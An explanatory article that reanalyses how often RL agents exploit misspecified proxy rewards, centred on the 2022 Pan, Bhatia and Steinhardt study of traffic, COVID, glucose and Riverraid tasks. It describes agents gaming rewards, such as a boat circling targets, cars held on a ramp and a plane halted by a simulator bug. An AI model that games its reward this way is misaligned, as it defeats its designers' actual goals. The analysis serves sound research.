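# How often reward flaws get exploited: controlled experiments with misspecified proxy rewards

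## What a proxy reward is, and what a rate of exploitation counts

Reward hacking, or exploitation, is behaviour by which a machine-learning system scores well on the measure its designers gave it while doing worse at what they wanted, or while bypassing the task altogether. Engineers have collected dozens of cases, which prove that it happens. How often it happens is harder to establish, and some researchers study this with controlled experiments. They write a reward with a known flaw, train a system on it, and keep a second score, the one they care about, for measurement only. If the system gains on the first score while losing on the second, it has exploited the flaw. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found exploitation for five of the nine flawed rewards they built. Whether five in nine is a high rate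 depends on what kind of cases the nine represent and how much had already gone wrong before the counting began.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the *agent*, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, the *environment*, and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a single number, the *reward*. The agent picks its actions according to a rule called its *policy*, which is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, the agent acts repeatedly while an algorithm adjusts those numbers to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward is the only feedback the agent gets on its actions, so the formula that produces it has to account for everything the designer wants.

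The agent's objective is the total reward over a whole run (an *episode*, such as one game), not just the next reward. The average total that a policy π earns under a reward function R is usually written J<sub>R</sub>(π), often with later rewards counted slightly less than early ones. This notation lets us compare how well the same policy does under two different reward functions.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), shows why the two standards can conflict. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark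 for racing games. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The *true reward* is the score that expresses what the designer wants, in this case something like finishing time and place. The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, here the game's points. Any difference between them is a *misspecification*, whether or not an agent exploits it.

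Designers train agents on points instead of finishing time partly because a reward given only at the finish line gives a beginner nothing to learn from. An agent that steers at random may never reach the line, so every policy it tries earns zero. Points along the way let it improve from the start. Practitioners call such intermediate rewards *shaping*, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, lists the boat race as an example of badly designed shaping. Other tasks have no direct measure of the goal. A company that recommends videos may want its users to be better off, but as Pan and colleagues point out, well-being is hard to measure, and engineers fall back on clicks or watch time. OpenAI adds that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well.

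### Three events, three probabilities

Between writing a reward and watching a boat go in circles, three separate things have to happen. The reward must be flawed. The flaw must be exploitable, meaning that some available behaviour scores better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. And the particular agent must find that behaviour. Each event presupposes the one before it, so the chance of observed exploitation is a plain product, with no assumption that the events are independent:

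**P(observed exploitation) = P(flaw) × P(exploitable, given a flaw) × P(found, given exploitable and this capability)**

The flaw in the boat race was that points came from hitting targets instead of from finishing. The boat could exploit this because the targets reappeared and three of them stood close enough together to circle. If each target had stayed down after the first hit, the points would still have been the wrong measure of a race, but the boat could have collected the lagoon's points only once.

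*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy example to separate the first two events, which people often conflate. A robot chooses which of three rooms to clean: attic, bedroom and kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the designer forgets the kitchen, the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This flaw can't be exploited, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the designer also forgets the bedroom, the flaw becomes exploitable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2).

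The general definition has the same form: a proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies such that moving from the first to the second raises J for the proxy and lowers J for the true reward. Hackability therefore depends on the two rewards and the set of available policies, not on what any agent has learned. In the second version of the example, a robot that cleans all three rooms earns the same proxy reward as one that cleans only the attic, so training on that proxy might produce either.

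The size of the second factor depends heavily on the definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent may randomise freely among its actions, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies alike. The harmless proxy above shows why. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. By this standard nearly every flaw is exploitable and the second factor is close to one. Skalse and colleagues describe this strictness as conservative.

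*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a test that is easier for a proxy to pass. It counts reward hacking only when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base. Doing slightly worse than some better conceivable policy no longer counts as hacking, and the second factor can be well below one. Neither definition is wrong, but figures based on one are not comparable with figures based on the other.

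The third factor is the agent's *capability*, which here means how well it can search for high-scoring behaviour. The CoastRunners boat had to get into the lagoon and then time its turns to the reappearance of the targets. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution like this, while a poorer one misses it and so stays closer to the intended outcome. Experimenters vary capability through the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. Training often settles on policies well short of the best available, so one agent's failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that a stronger agent would also fail. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running animal that, under better optimisation, started cartwheeling and outdid earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

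In controlled experiments, researchers plant the flaw, so every reward in the sample is misspecified before training starts. This sets the first factor to one, and the resulting rate estimates only the product of the other two. Suppose that 40 of 100 projects train on a flawed reward, that 20 of the 40 flaws are exploitable, and that agents find 10 of those 20. The measured exploitation rate would then depend on the sample, even with the same agents and flaws. A survey of all 100 projects would find 10 percent. An experiment that rebuilt the 40 flawed rewards would find 25 percent. An experiment that used only the 20 flaws already known to be exploitable would find 50 percent, because the first two factors would both be one.

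### Why sixty examples give no rate

Lists of examples came before controlled experiments. In the 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues called these behaviours common and said their collection had around 60 examples, drawn from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. The behaviours may well be common, but 60 examples cannot show this, because nobody counted the projects in which an agent trained on an imperfect reward and did nothing notable. Sixty cases would be 10 percent of 600 projects but only 0.1 percent of 60,000. OpenAI describes CoastRunners, the boat race, as one of the games it had been training on, but does not say how many others there were.

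The numerator is no more reliable than the denominator, because many dull failures are never recorded. Reward design is mostly informal tinkering, in which the designer trains an agent, dislikes the result, changes the formula and trains again. If a simulated car crawls along because the penalty for braking is too high, the designer lowers the penalty and writes nothing down. A more striking failure, such as a boat on fire in a lagoon, gets shared as a video. The collection also leaves out more of the dull cases because it was meant for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions.

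People who keep records of AI accidents face the same problem. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe that a raw count of incidents depends on how willing people are to report them, how much the systems are used, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. They also note that news-based databases over-represent acute and dramatic events. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which studies one such database, finds that accumulated reports typically reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. Both works concern harm from deployed systems, so they apply to anecdotes from training only by analogy, but the analogy is close. The list of reward hacks held 30 entries in April 2018 and about twice as many two years later. More people may have been training agents, more of them may have been submitting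 examples, or agents may have been exploiting rewards more often, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the length of the list alone. A commenter on *specification gaming examples in ai*, a forum post about the list, reported that a period of publicity brought in new submissions.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded incidents as a hard lower bound, since the true number cannot be smaller. That bound is useful as a count, but it helps very little in estimating the share of projects affected, because a minimum of 60 out of an unknown total could be almost any small percentage.

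### Per proxy, per trained policy, per task attempt

An experiment usually has more than one possible denominator for an exploitation rate. The rate *per proxy* is the share of reward functions for which researchers found exploitation. The rate *per trained policy* is the share of trained agents that exploit. The same proxy may produce many agents, since researchers repeat training with different network sizes or random starting points. The rate *per task attempt* is the share of attempts, such as single games, in which exploitation occurred.

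In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train five policies on each of four flawed proxies and let every policy make ten attempts, for a total of 20 policies and 200 attempts. Under proxy A, three policies exploit the flaw, in nine, six and three of their ten attempts. Under proxy B, one policy exploits the flaw in two attempts. No policy exploits the flaws in C or D.

| | Policies trained | Policies that exploited | Attempts | Attempts with exploitation |
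|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 5 | 3 | 50 | 18 |
| Proxy B | 5 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Proxy C | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Proxy D | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 4 | 200 | 20 |

We could accurately report the rate of exploitation as 50 percent per proxy (2 of 4), 20 percent per trained policy (4 of 20) or 10 percent per task attempt (20 of 200).

The first two figures also depend on a rule that the table doesn't state. A policy counts as exploiting if it exploits in at least one attempt, and a proxy counts as exploited if at least one policy trained on it does so. If a policy instead has to exploit in more than half of its attempts, only two policies in the same runs qualify, both under proxy A. The rate per trained policy then drops to 10 percent and the rate per proxy to 25 percent.

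If a single exploiting run is enough to count a proxy as exploited, studies that train more agents on each proxy will also tend to report a higher rate per proxy. For example, if each training run has an independent 10 percent chance of ending in exploitation, the chance of seeing at least one case is 41 percent with five runs and 88 percent with twenty.

The right unit depends on who is asking. A designer who wants to know whether a class of reward functions is safe to optimise at all needs the rate per proxy. Someone about to train a single agent needs the rate per trained policy, preferably at that agent's level of capability. Someone who already has the agent and plans to run it a thousand times needs the rate per attempt. Pan and colleagues use two of these units in one paper. One of their traffic proxies, which rewards average speed where the true reward concerns commuting time, is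 among the five proxies out of nine that they count as exploited. For a separate test, one author sorted the policies trained on that proxy into acceptable and problematic, set aside the ambiguous ones, and judged 7 of the remaining 23 (30 percent) problematic.

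## The 2022 study of nine proxy rewards in four environments

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. Each case is worth examining because several of the judgments behind the count of five exploited rewards depend on how one defines the true reward or varies the agents' capability.

### The four tasks

Pan and colleagues chose tasks in which a designer has to balance several aims at once. One is traffic control, in a simulator called Flow. Most of the simulated cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can but slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, and it observes the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it. In one road layout, called merge, cars from an on-ramp join a highway. In the other, called bottleneck, one to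 four autonomous cars and 10 to 20 simulated human drivers pass through a stretch where the highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

In the COVID task, the agent sets social-distancing rules, which have five stages of strictness, for a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and can tighten the rules, loosen them or leave them alone. Strict rules help public health and hurt the economy. In the glucose task, the agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, who eats meals and wears a sensor that gives noisy readings. Every five minutes, it receives the readings and doses from the past four hours and decides how much insulin to give. The remaining task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and earns points by destroying enemies. The agent sees only the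 screen's pixels and picks from 18 actions.

The learning algorithm also differs between tasks. For traffic and COVID, Pan and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. For glucose they used SAC (soft actor-critic), which encourages the policy to keep some randomness in its actions, and for Riverraid they used IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once. Where they could, they kept the original software's settings, except for the learning rate and network size. A difference in results between two tasks could therefore come from the task, the algorithm or the particular reward flaws, and nine cases are too few to separate these causes.

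The researchers otherwise used the same procedure throughout, training each agent on the proxy and then scoring it on the true reward. They repeated this with networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest, depending on the task. They counted a proxy as leading to misalignment if the true reward dropped. The comparison is mostly between larger and smaller agents trained on the same proxy, not between agents and a human driver or doctor. The caption of the results table gives no minimum size for the drop.

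### Three kinds of flaw

Pan and colleagues sort their nine flaws into three kinds and illustrate each with traffic.

*Misweighting* means that the proxy and the true reward contain the same aims but give them different importance. For example, a city might want short commutes and little acceleration, because acceleration raises carbon emissions. A proxy that rewards short commutes but penalises acceleration too lightly is misweighted.

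In an *ontological* flaw, the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to capture the same concept. Congestion, for example, could reasonably mean long average commutes or low average speed, and on most roads the two occur together.

A proxy has a flaw of *scope* when it covers too small an area or too short a time. If monitoring every road costs too much, a city might measure speed only on its highways. An agent could then score well by pushing congestion onto local streets.

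The nine cases came out as follows.

| Task | Kind of flaw | True reward | What the proxy does instead | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Same | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes |
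| Traffic | Scope | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Low economic, health and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Points scored while moving smoothly | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Game score | Rewards surviving while shooting as little as possible | No |
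| Glucose | Ontological | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes |

In every "yes" case except glucose, the fall came abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

The exploits vary considerably. In the COVID task, larger networks tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones. Acting early kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it scored very well on a proxy that counts only health and the economy. But it meant imposing strict rules when the public could see few signs of an epidemic, and the true reward also counts the political damage from doing that.

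In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At these prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, so the true reward, judged for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, fell.

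A misweighted proxy can be harmless until the error is large enough to change which behaviour scores highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of cars can drive briskly, with a commute cost of 40 and an acceleration cost of 10, or gently, with costs of 45 and 4. The true reward subtracts both costs in full, so brisk driving earns −50 and gentle driving −49. A proxy that counts acceleration at 90 percent of its proper weight gives −49 and −48.6, so an agent trained on it still has reason to drive gently. At 50 percent, the scores are −45 and −47, which favours brisk driving. The preference flips when the weight drops below five sixths of its proper value.

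### The car that never merges

The highway merge, which used average speed as a proxy for commute time, is the clearest example of an ontological flaw becoming exploitable. Pan and colleagues found that smaller networks learned to merge the autonomous cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped them on the ramp and never let them merge.

Another example with invented numbers shows why this increases the proxy reward. Suppose 20 cars are on a highway and one autonomous car is on the ramp, all with 1,000 metres to travel. All 21 cars drive at 20 metres per second if the autonomous car merges, but the other 20 drive at 25 metres per second if it waits on the ramp.

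| | The car merges | The car waits on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Average speed (proxy)** | **20 m/s** | **23.8 m/s** |
| Commute of each highway car | 50 s | 40 s |
| Commute of the ramp car | 50 s | Never ends |
| **Average commute, counted after 10 minutes** | **50 s** | **66.7 s and rising** |

The stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, because it is one car in 21 and its speed cannot go below zero, but its commute time can grow indefinitely. After the car has waited T seconds, the average commute is (20 × 40 + T) / 21, which exceeds 50 seconds once T passes 250. Someone who watched for only four minutes would see an improvement on both measures.

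Whether this exploit raises the reward also depends on traffic. With N cars on the highway and one stopped on the ramp, the average speed is 25N / (N + 1), which is higher than 20 only if N is greater than 4. With three cars on the highway, stopping the ramp car would lower the average speed to 18.75, so the agent would have no reason to do it. The same misspecified reward therefore encourages this exploit only on busier roads. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp.

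Whether this policy counts as a failure depends as much on the true reward as on the proxy. Twenty of the 21 drivers save ten seconds when the car on the ramp stays there, so the policy would be an improvement if the designer cared about the median commute instead of the mean.

### The count by task and by flaw

Of the nine proxies, the true reward fell for five, or 56 percent. They divide unevenly between tasks and kinds of flaw.

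| | Misweighting | Ontological | Scope | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| COVID | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – | 1 of 2 |
| Riverraid | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | 0 of 2 |
| Glucose | – | 1 of 1 | – | 1 of 1 |
| All | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 9 |

The data are too thin to show that ontological flaws are more dangerous than misweighted ones. Four of the eight misweighted and ontological proxies led to a fall. If the kind of flaw made no difference, those four would still split three to one or more unevenly between the two kinds in 34 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about 49 percent. A difference is plausible, because a slightly wrong weight may leave the best behaviour unchanged, while a different quantity can diverge from the intended one without limit, as speed and commute time do. The only scope flaw shows that such a flaw can be exploited, but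 not how often.

Traffic also contributes a lot to the total. Without it, the count is two of five.

### Verdicts that could go the other way

Both Riverraid rows read "No", but Pan and colleagues describe unwelcome behaviour under both proxies.

The ontological Riverraid proxy, called a "pacifist run" in the paper, rewards the agent for staying alive and for shooting as little as possible, while the true reward is the score in this shooting game. This deliberately flawed proxy turned out to be harmless as networks grew. The two rewards unexpectedly rose together because larger networks steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found an accidental bug in the simulator that halts the plane at the start of the level. The game clock keeps running while the plane neither shoots nor crashes, so the pacifist reward climbs.

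The "No" is defensible if it means that true reward doesn't fall as networks get larger. It is harder to defend if it means that no agent trained on this proxy scored well while bypassing the task, because a plane that never leaves the start has bypassed it. Counting the bug as exploitation raises the total to six of nine proxies (67 percent) and the total for ontological flaws to four of four.

The misweighted Riverraid proxy gives too little weight to smooth movement. When Pan and colleagues varied training time rather than network size, true reward first rose along with the proxy and then declined. That is exploitation by the ordinary definition, but the proxy is marked "No" in the table, most likely because the table records what happened as networks grew. The table may also be older than the training experiment, since the abstract of an earlier workshop version lists network size, action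 precision and observation noise as measures of capability, but not training time. Adding only this case to the count also gives six of nine, with misweighting at two of four. Adding both this case and the bug gives seven of nine (78 percent) and raises Riverraid from zero of two to two of two.

The glucose verdict could instead change from "Yes" to "No". It is a "Yes" only because Pan and colleagues take the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. They justify this with the case of a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment, but their results table lists the task's objective as minimising health risk. If the designer wants to minimise health risk, an agent that lowers it while spending more on insulin has done what the designer wanted, and the total drops to four of nine (44 percent).

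Later researchers mostly see the task this second way. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same kind of glucose simulator but makes patient health the true reward and gives the proxy a strong preference for saving money on insulin. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do the same and describe the resulting policy as sacrificing the patient's health for low costs. Researchers have therefore reported exploitation with the two rewards in either role, and the experimenter decides which one counts as the "true" reward. Health and cost conflict, so an agent that optimises one alone will tend to neglect the other.

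The other tasks also leave room for such decisions. *Correlated Proxies* defines the true reward for traffic as total commute time, while *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also includes gentle acceleration. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives its traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks two alternative true rewards each.

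With these changes, the count ranges from four to seven of the same nine proxies, without accounting for chance. Pan and colleagues report five of nine, which is a fair count of the proxies for which true reward fell as networks grew, given their choice of true rewards.

### The share of policies

Pan and colleagues also collected a set of trained policies to test whether software could detect a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. The 7 of 23 policies judged problematic under the average-speed proxy come from this set. Across all five groups in the set, one author judged 38 of 74 policies (51 percent) problematic, again leaving out the ambiguous ones.

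| Task and kind of flaw | Labelled policies | Problematic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Highway merge, scope | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| Highway merge, ontological | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| COVID, ontological | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| All | 74 | 38 | 51% |

The 51 percent and the 56 percent per proxy measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. The set contains no policies from Riverraid, glucose or the misweighted COVID proxy. It covers five of the nine proxies, and true reward fell for at least four of those five if the bottleneck policies were trained on the proxy that underpenalises lane changes. That assumption is reasonable because the number of lanes shrinks at the bottleneck, but Pan and colleagues identify the policies only by road layout and kind of flaw.

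If it is right, the ten misweighted merge policies must have trained on the proxy that underpenalises acceleration, which has a "No" in the results table. Yet seven of the ten were labelled problematic. Both results can hold because the author who labelled the policies compared their true rewards and didn't require a high proxy reward, so a network that drives badly could be labelled problematic without exploiting the proxy. The trusted policy for this group was the largest of the five trusted policies, with two hidden layers of 96 units each. This is consistent with some of the poor scores coming from smaller networks that never learned the task well, but the published counts aren't enough to tell whether they did.

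Leaving out ambiguous policies also affects the share. If there had been ten of them, the share of problematic policies among all 84 could have been anywhere from 45 percent (none of the ten problematic) to 57 percent (all ten). Exploitation was also more common in larger networks, so training more of them would raise the share even with the same proxies. The 38 of 74 is best read as a description of a test set, which needed enough of both good and bad policies to be useful.

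### What five in nine implies for other rewards

The observed rate is 5/9, or 56 percent, but a small sample can miss the population's rate by a wide margin. Even under the generous assumptions that the nine proxies were a random sample from a large population of flawed rewards and that the verdicts are all correct, the data are consistent with agents exploiting anywhere from about 27 to 81 percent of flawed rewards. This range is the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. It contains every possible rate p for which the observed 5/9 lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/9).

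Changing the contested verdicts shifts the interval but hardly narrows it. A count of four out of nine gives an interval of 19 to 73 percent, and seven out of nine gives 45 to 94 percent.

The calculation also treats the nine results as independent, which they are not. Four of the proxies share the traffic simulator, the PPO algorithm and the same true objective. Two of those four, average speed and speed near the merge, both reward fast traffic on the highway, so an agent may be able to satisfy both by holding cars back. If all proxies within a task always came out alike, the nine results would carry about as much information as four independent ones, and the same formula would give roughly 18 to 88 percent. The actual results in traffic and COVID were mixed, so this extreme case overstates the problem, but the interval should still be wider than 27 to 81 percent.

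A wider interval would not solve the main problem, which is that Pan and colleagues built these proxies rather than sampling them from a population. They wanted examples of several kinds of flaw in varied tasks, and there is no list of all flawed rewards to sample from. Researchers who want to study exploitation have some reason to choose flaws that look exploitable, which would push the rate up. However, Pan and colleagues published four cases in which larger networks did no damage, so they evidently did not keep only the cases that showed damage. No formula can correct for this kind of choice, because it depends on which proxies they could have built but didn't. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that nine cases would leave even under ideal sampling.

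The study shows that plausible-looking proxies can be exploited in several quite different simulators, but that this doesn't always happen. A few clear cases are enough to support both findings, even without a representative sample.

### Exploitation despite positive correlation

Pan and colleagues tested whether checking a proxy's correlation with the true reward in advance could show that the proxy was safe to optimise. They calculated the correlation for agents within the first one percent of training and again when proxy reward was highest. Each calculation used 30 runs of the agent through its task.

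Exploitation occurred even where the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation. The correlation was lower for the fully trained agent than for the early one, but still high. Of the four cases tested, only the highway merge in which average speed replaced commute time had a negative correlation. The strength of the correlation still mattered, since highly correlated pairs showed no exploitation and negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

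The correlation between proxy and true reward can miss exploitation because it compares different runs of the same policy, while exploitation is a change from one policy to another. In an invented example, a small agent earns proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in three runs, with true rewards of 5, 6 and 7. A large agent earns proxy rewards of 4, 5 and 6, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The two rewards are perfectly correlated for each agent, perhaps because light traffic on some days raises both. But replacing the small agent with the large one raises the average proxy reward from 2 to 5 and lowers the average true reward from 6 to 2. A designer with data only from the small agent would have seen no sign of this drop.

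*Correlated Proxies* finds the same pattern, but it measures the correlation under its base policies instead of under an agent already in training. Average speed and commute time agree well under human-like driving, whereas Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between them in their merge task. The results are compatible because a correlation depends on which situations the policy gets into. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so the agent that does is outside the range of behaviour in which the proxy was reliable.

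The damage was large in each of the three tasks that *Correlated Proxies* reuses from the 2022 study. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs with different random starting points. All are negative, so closer to zero is better. The glucose figures use patient health as the true reward.

| | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
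| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

In all three tasks, the agent did worse than the base policy it could have copied when trained on the proxy, and better when trained on the true reward. This makes it unlikely that the losses in the 2022 study came only from comparing large networks with unusually good small ones. *Correlated Proxies* took these tasks from the 2022 study because they were known examples of reward hacking, so its three-out-of-three result shows how reliably the effect reappears where researchers already expect it, and does not add three cases to the original nine.

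## How exploitation changed as the agents became more capable

Pan and colleagues made their agents more capable in four ways. They tested larger networks on all nine proxies, but tested longer training, more precise actions and better observations on only one proxy each.

| Capability measure | Where they varied it | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All nine proxies | Generally rose | Fell for five |
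| Training steps | Riverraid, smooth movement underweighted | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Highway merge, average speed | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Quality of observations | COVID, political cost ignored | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

The experiments cover only 12 of the 36 possible combinations of four capability measures and nine proxy rewards, so most of the evidence that capability leads to exploitation is about network size.

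### Four ways to strengthen an agent

Pan and colleagues changed network size by varying the width and depth of both the *actor*, which chooses actions, and the *critic*, which estimates future reward during training. Because both networks grew at once, a larger agent could represent more complicated behaviour and also learn from better estimates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues also note that larger networks do not always produce more capable agents, so they checked other measures.

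Longer training led to exploitation of the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement, although larger networks had not. Evidently, a proxy that holds up under one kind of increase in capability can fail under another.

The researchers varied the agent's precision by rounding its requested acceleration to the nearest multiple of a coarser or finer step. With a step of 1 metre per second squared, for example, a request for 0.4 becomes 0, while a step of 0.1 lets the car carry it out exactly. Halving the step keeps every old action available and adds new ones between them. With network size held fixed, true reward fell as the steps became finer.

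In the COVID task, better observation meant randomly testing more of the simulated population, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of the epidemic. True reward fell slightly. A likely reason is that an agent that notices an outbreak sooner can restrict people before the public sees the need, but Pan and colleagues report only the rewards for this experiment, not when the restrictions began.

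The proxy reward hardly changed in either the precision test or the observation test, so these tests don't show agents getting better at pursuing the proxy. This is a weaker result than the usual form of exploitation, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, though the designer is worse off in either case. A possible explanation is that many policies earn nearly the same proxy reward. Training on the proxy doesn't favor the policies among these that also do well on the true reward, and a wider choice of actions may add more policies that do badly on it.

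### Sudden falls and gradual ones

For four of the nine proxies, the true reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these shifts *phase transitions* and define them as thresholds where proxy reward rapidly rises and true reward rapidly drops. They argue that both rewards shift suddenly because the agent has started behaving differently.

In the highway merge, for example, the smaller networks merged the autonomous cars and the larger ones stopped them on the ramp, and there may be no useful behaviour in between. A car that creeps onto the highway could hold up traffic more than one that merges briskly or stays on the ramp. An agent that improves by small adjustments would then keep merging until it was capable enough to find the other strategy, so its behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability grew smoothly.

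In the COVID case, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, but a policy could in principle move the date forward one day at a time. The behaviour therefore doesn't fall into two obvious kinds as it does on the ramp, though the true reward may still shift suddenly if the political cost rises steeply at some point. The other two sudden falls occurred under the proxy that underpenalises lane changes and the one that measures speed only near the merge. Pan and colleagues mark a transition for both but do not describe the behaviour on either side of it.

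In glucose control, true reward fell without a sudden shift. The prices in that task suggest why. An emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so an extra unit is worth its price only if it lowers the expected number of visits by at least 1 in 4,200. An agent rewarded only for lowering health risk will keep adding insulin past that point, as long as each unit lowers the risk a little. But an extra unit that does not raise the risk adds at most its own price of 32 cents to the expected cost, so a small change in dosing causes only a small loss. In the traffic task, a small change in driving can determine whether a car reaches the highway at all, and a car that never does adds to the average commute for as long as the simulation runs.

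### What a test on small agents would have found

If Pan and colleagues had trained only networks below all four thresholds, and if true reward was steady in that range, they would have found no exploitation in the four sudden cases. Only the glucose proxy could still have counted, so the rate would have been at most one of nine (11 percent) instead of five of nine (56 percent), with the same simulators and reward flaws. An exploitation rate should therefore be reported with the agents' level of capability as well as a denominator.

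The "No" verdicts likewise hold only up to the largest network tested.

None of this means that true reward must fall as agents improve. If the large agent can carry out every policy that the small one can, the best proxy reward available to it is at least as high:

**max J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) over the larger set ≥ max J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) over the smaller set**

A more capable agent's best policy under the proxy is not guaranteed to earn a higher true reward. In the "pacifist" version of Riverraid, larger networks steered better and raised both proxy and true reward. More capable agents are better at finding behavior that earns proxy reward, and the result for the designer depends on what that behavior is.

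Chance also makes it harder to test a small agent. If none of five training runs produces a policy that exploits a flaw, the true rate per trained policy at that size could still be as high as 45 percent. At that rate, five runs would produce no exploiting policies about one time in twenty (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05).

### Whether the thresholds are as sharp as they look

A plot of reward against network size can show a sharp drop even without a real threshold, for example when there are few training runs at each size. In describing how they varied network size, Pan and colleagues give the range of sizes but not how many runs, with different random starting points, they did at each one. Researchers in this field usually do few runs because training is expensive. Wu (2024), in lecture slides on evaluation, gives five or fewer as typical.

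With few runs per size, a gradual change can look sudden. Suppose the chance that a trained agent learns to stop on the ramp is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing network sizes. The risk rises in even steps, but a researcher who trains one agent at each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a clean switch, with every smaller agent merging and every larger one stopping. Averaging over many agents at each size would show the gradual increase. Each agent would still either merge or stop, so the sudden change in behaviour would be real, but no particular network size would cause it.

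Pan and colleagues estimated the true reward of each policy in their labelled set by averaging over 5 to 32 runs of the same trained agent. This reduces the noise from traffic or infections in any one run, but it doesn't show what a second agent of the same size would have learned.

Wide gaps between the tested model sizes can also make a gradual decline look sudden. In a network with two equally wide hidden layers, doubling the width quadruples the number of connections between them. If a researcher tests widths of 32 and 64, a decline spread evenly over that fourfold range will look like a drop between neighbouring points. Pan and colleagues varied model size to produce the 23 policies in the labelled set for the average-speed merge, but the number of policies alone doesn't determine the spacing. If all 23 had different sizes, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range,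 each would be about 23 percent larger than the last. If they came from roughly five runs at each of five sizes over the same range, each size would be about three times the last.

The set is also poorly suited to finding a gradual transition because it leaves out the policies that one author judged ambiguous. Agents with middling true reward would show the decline partway through, but they are also the most likely to seem ambiguous. A clean division between good and bad policies in the set is therefore no evidence of a clean division in the original results.

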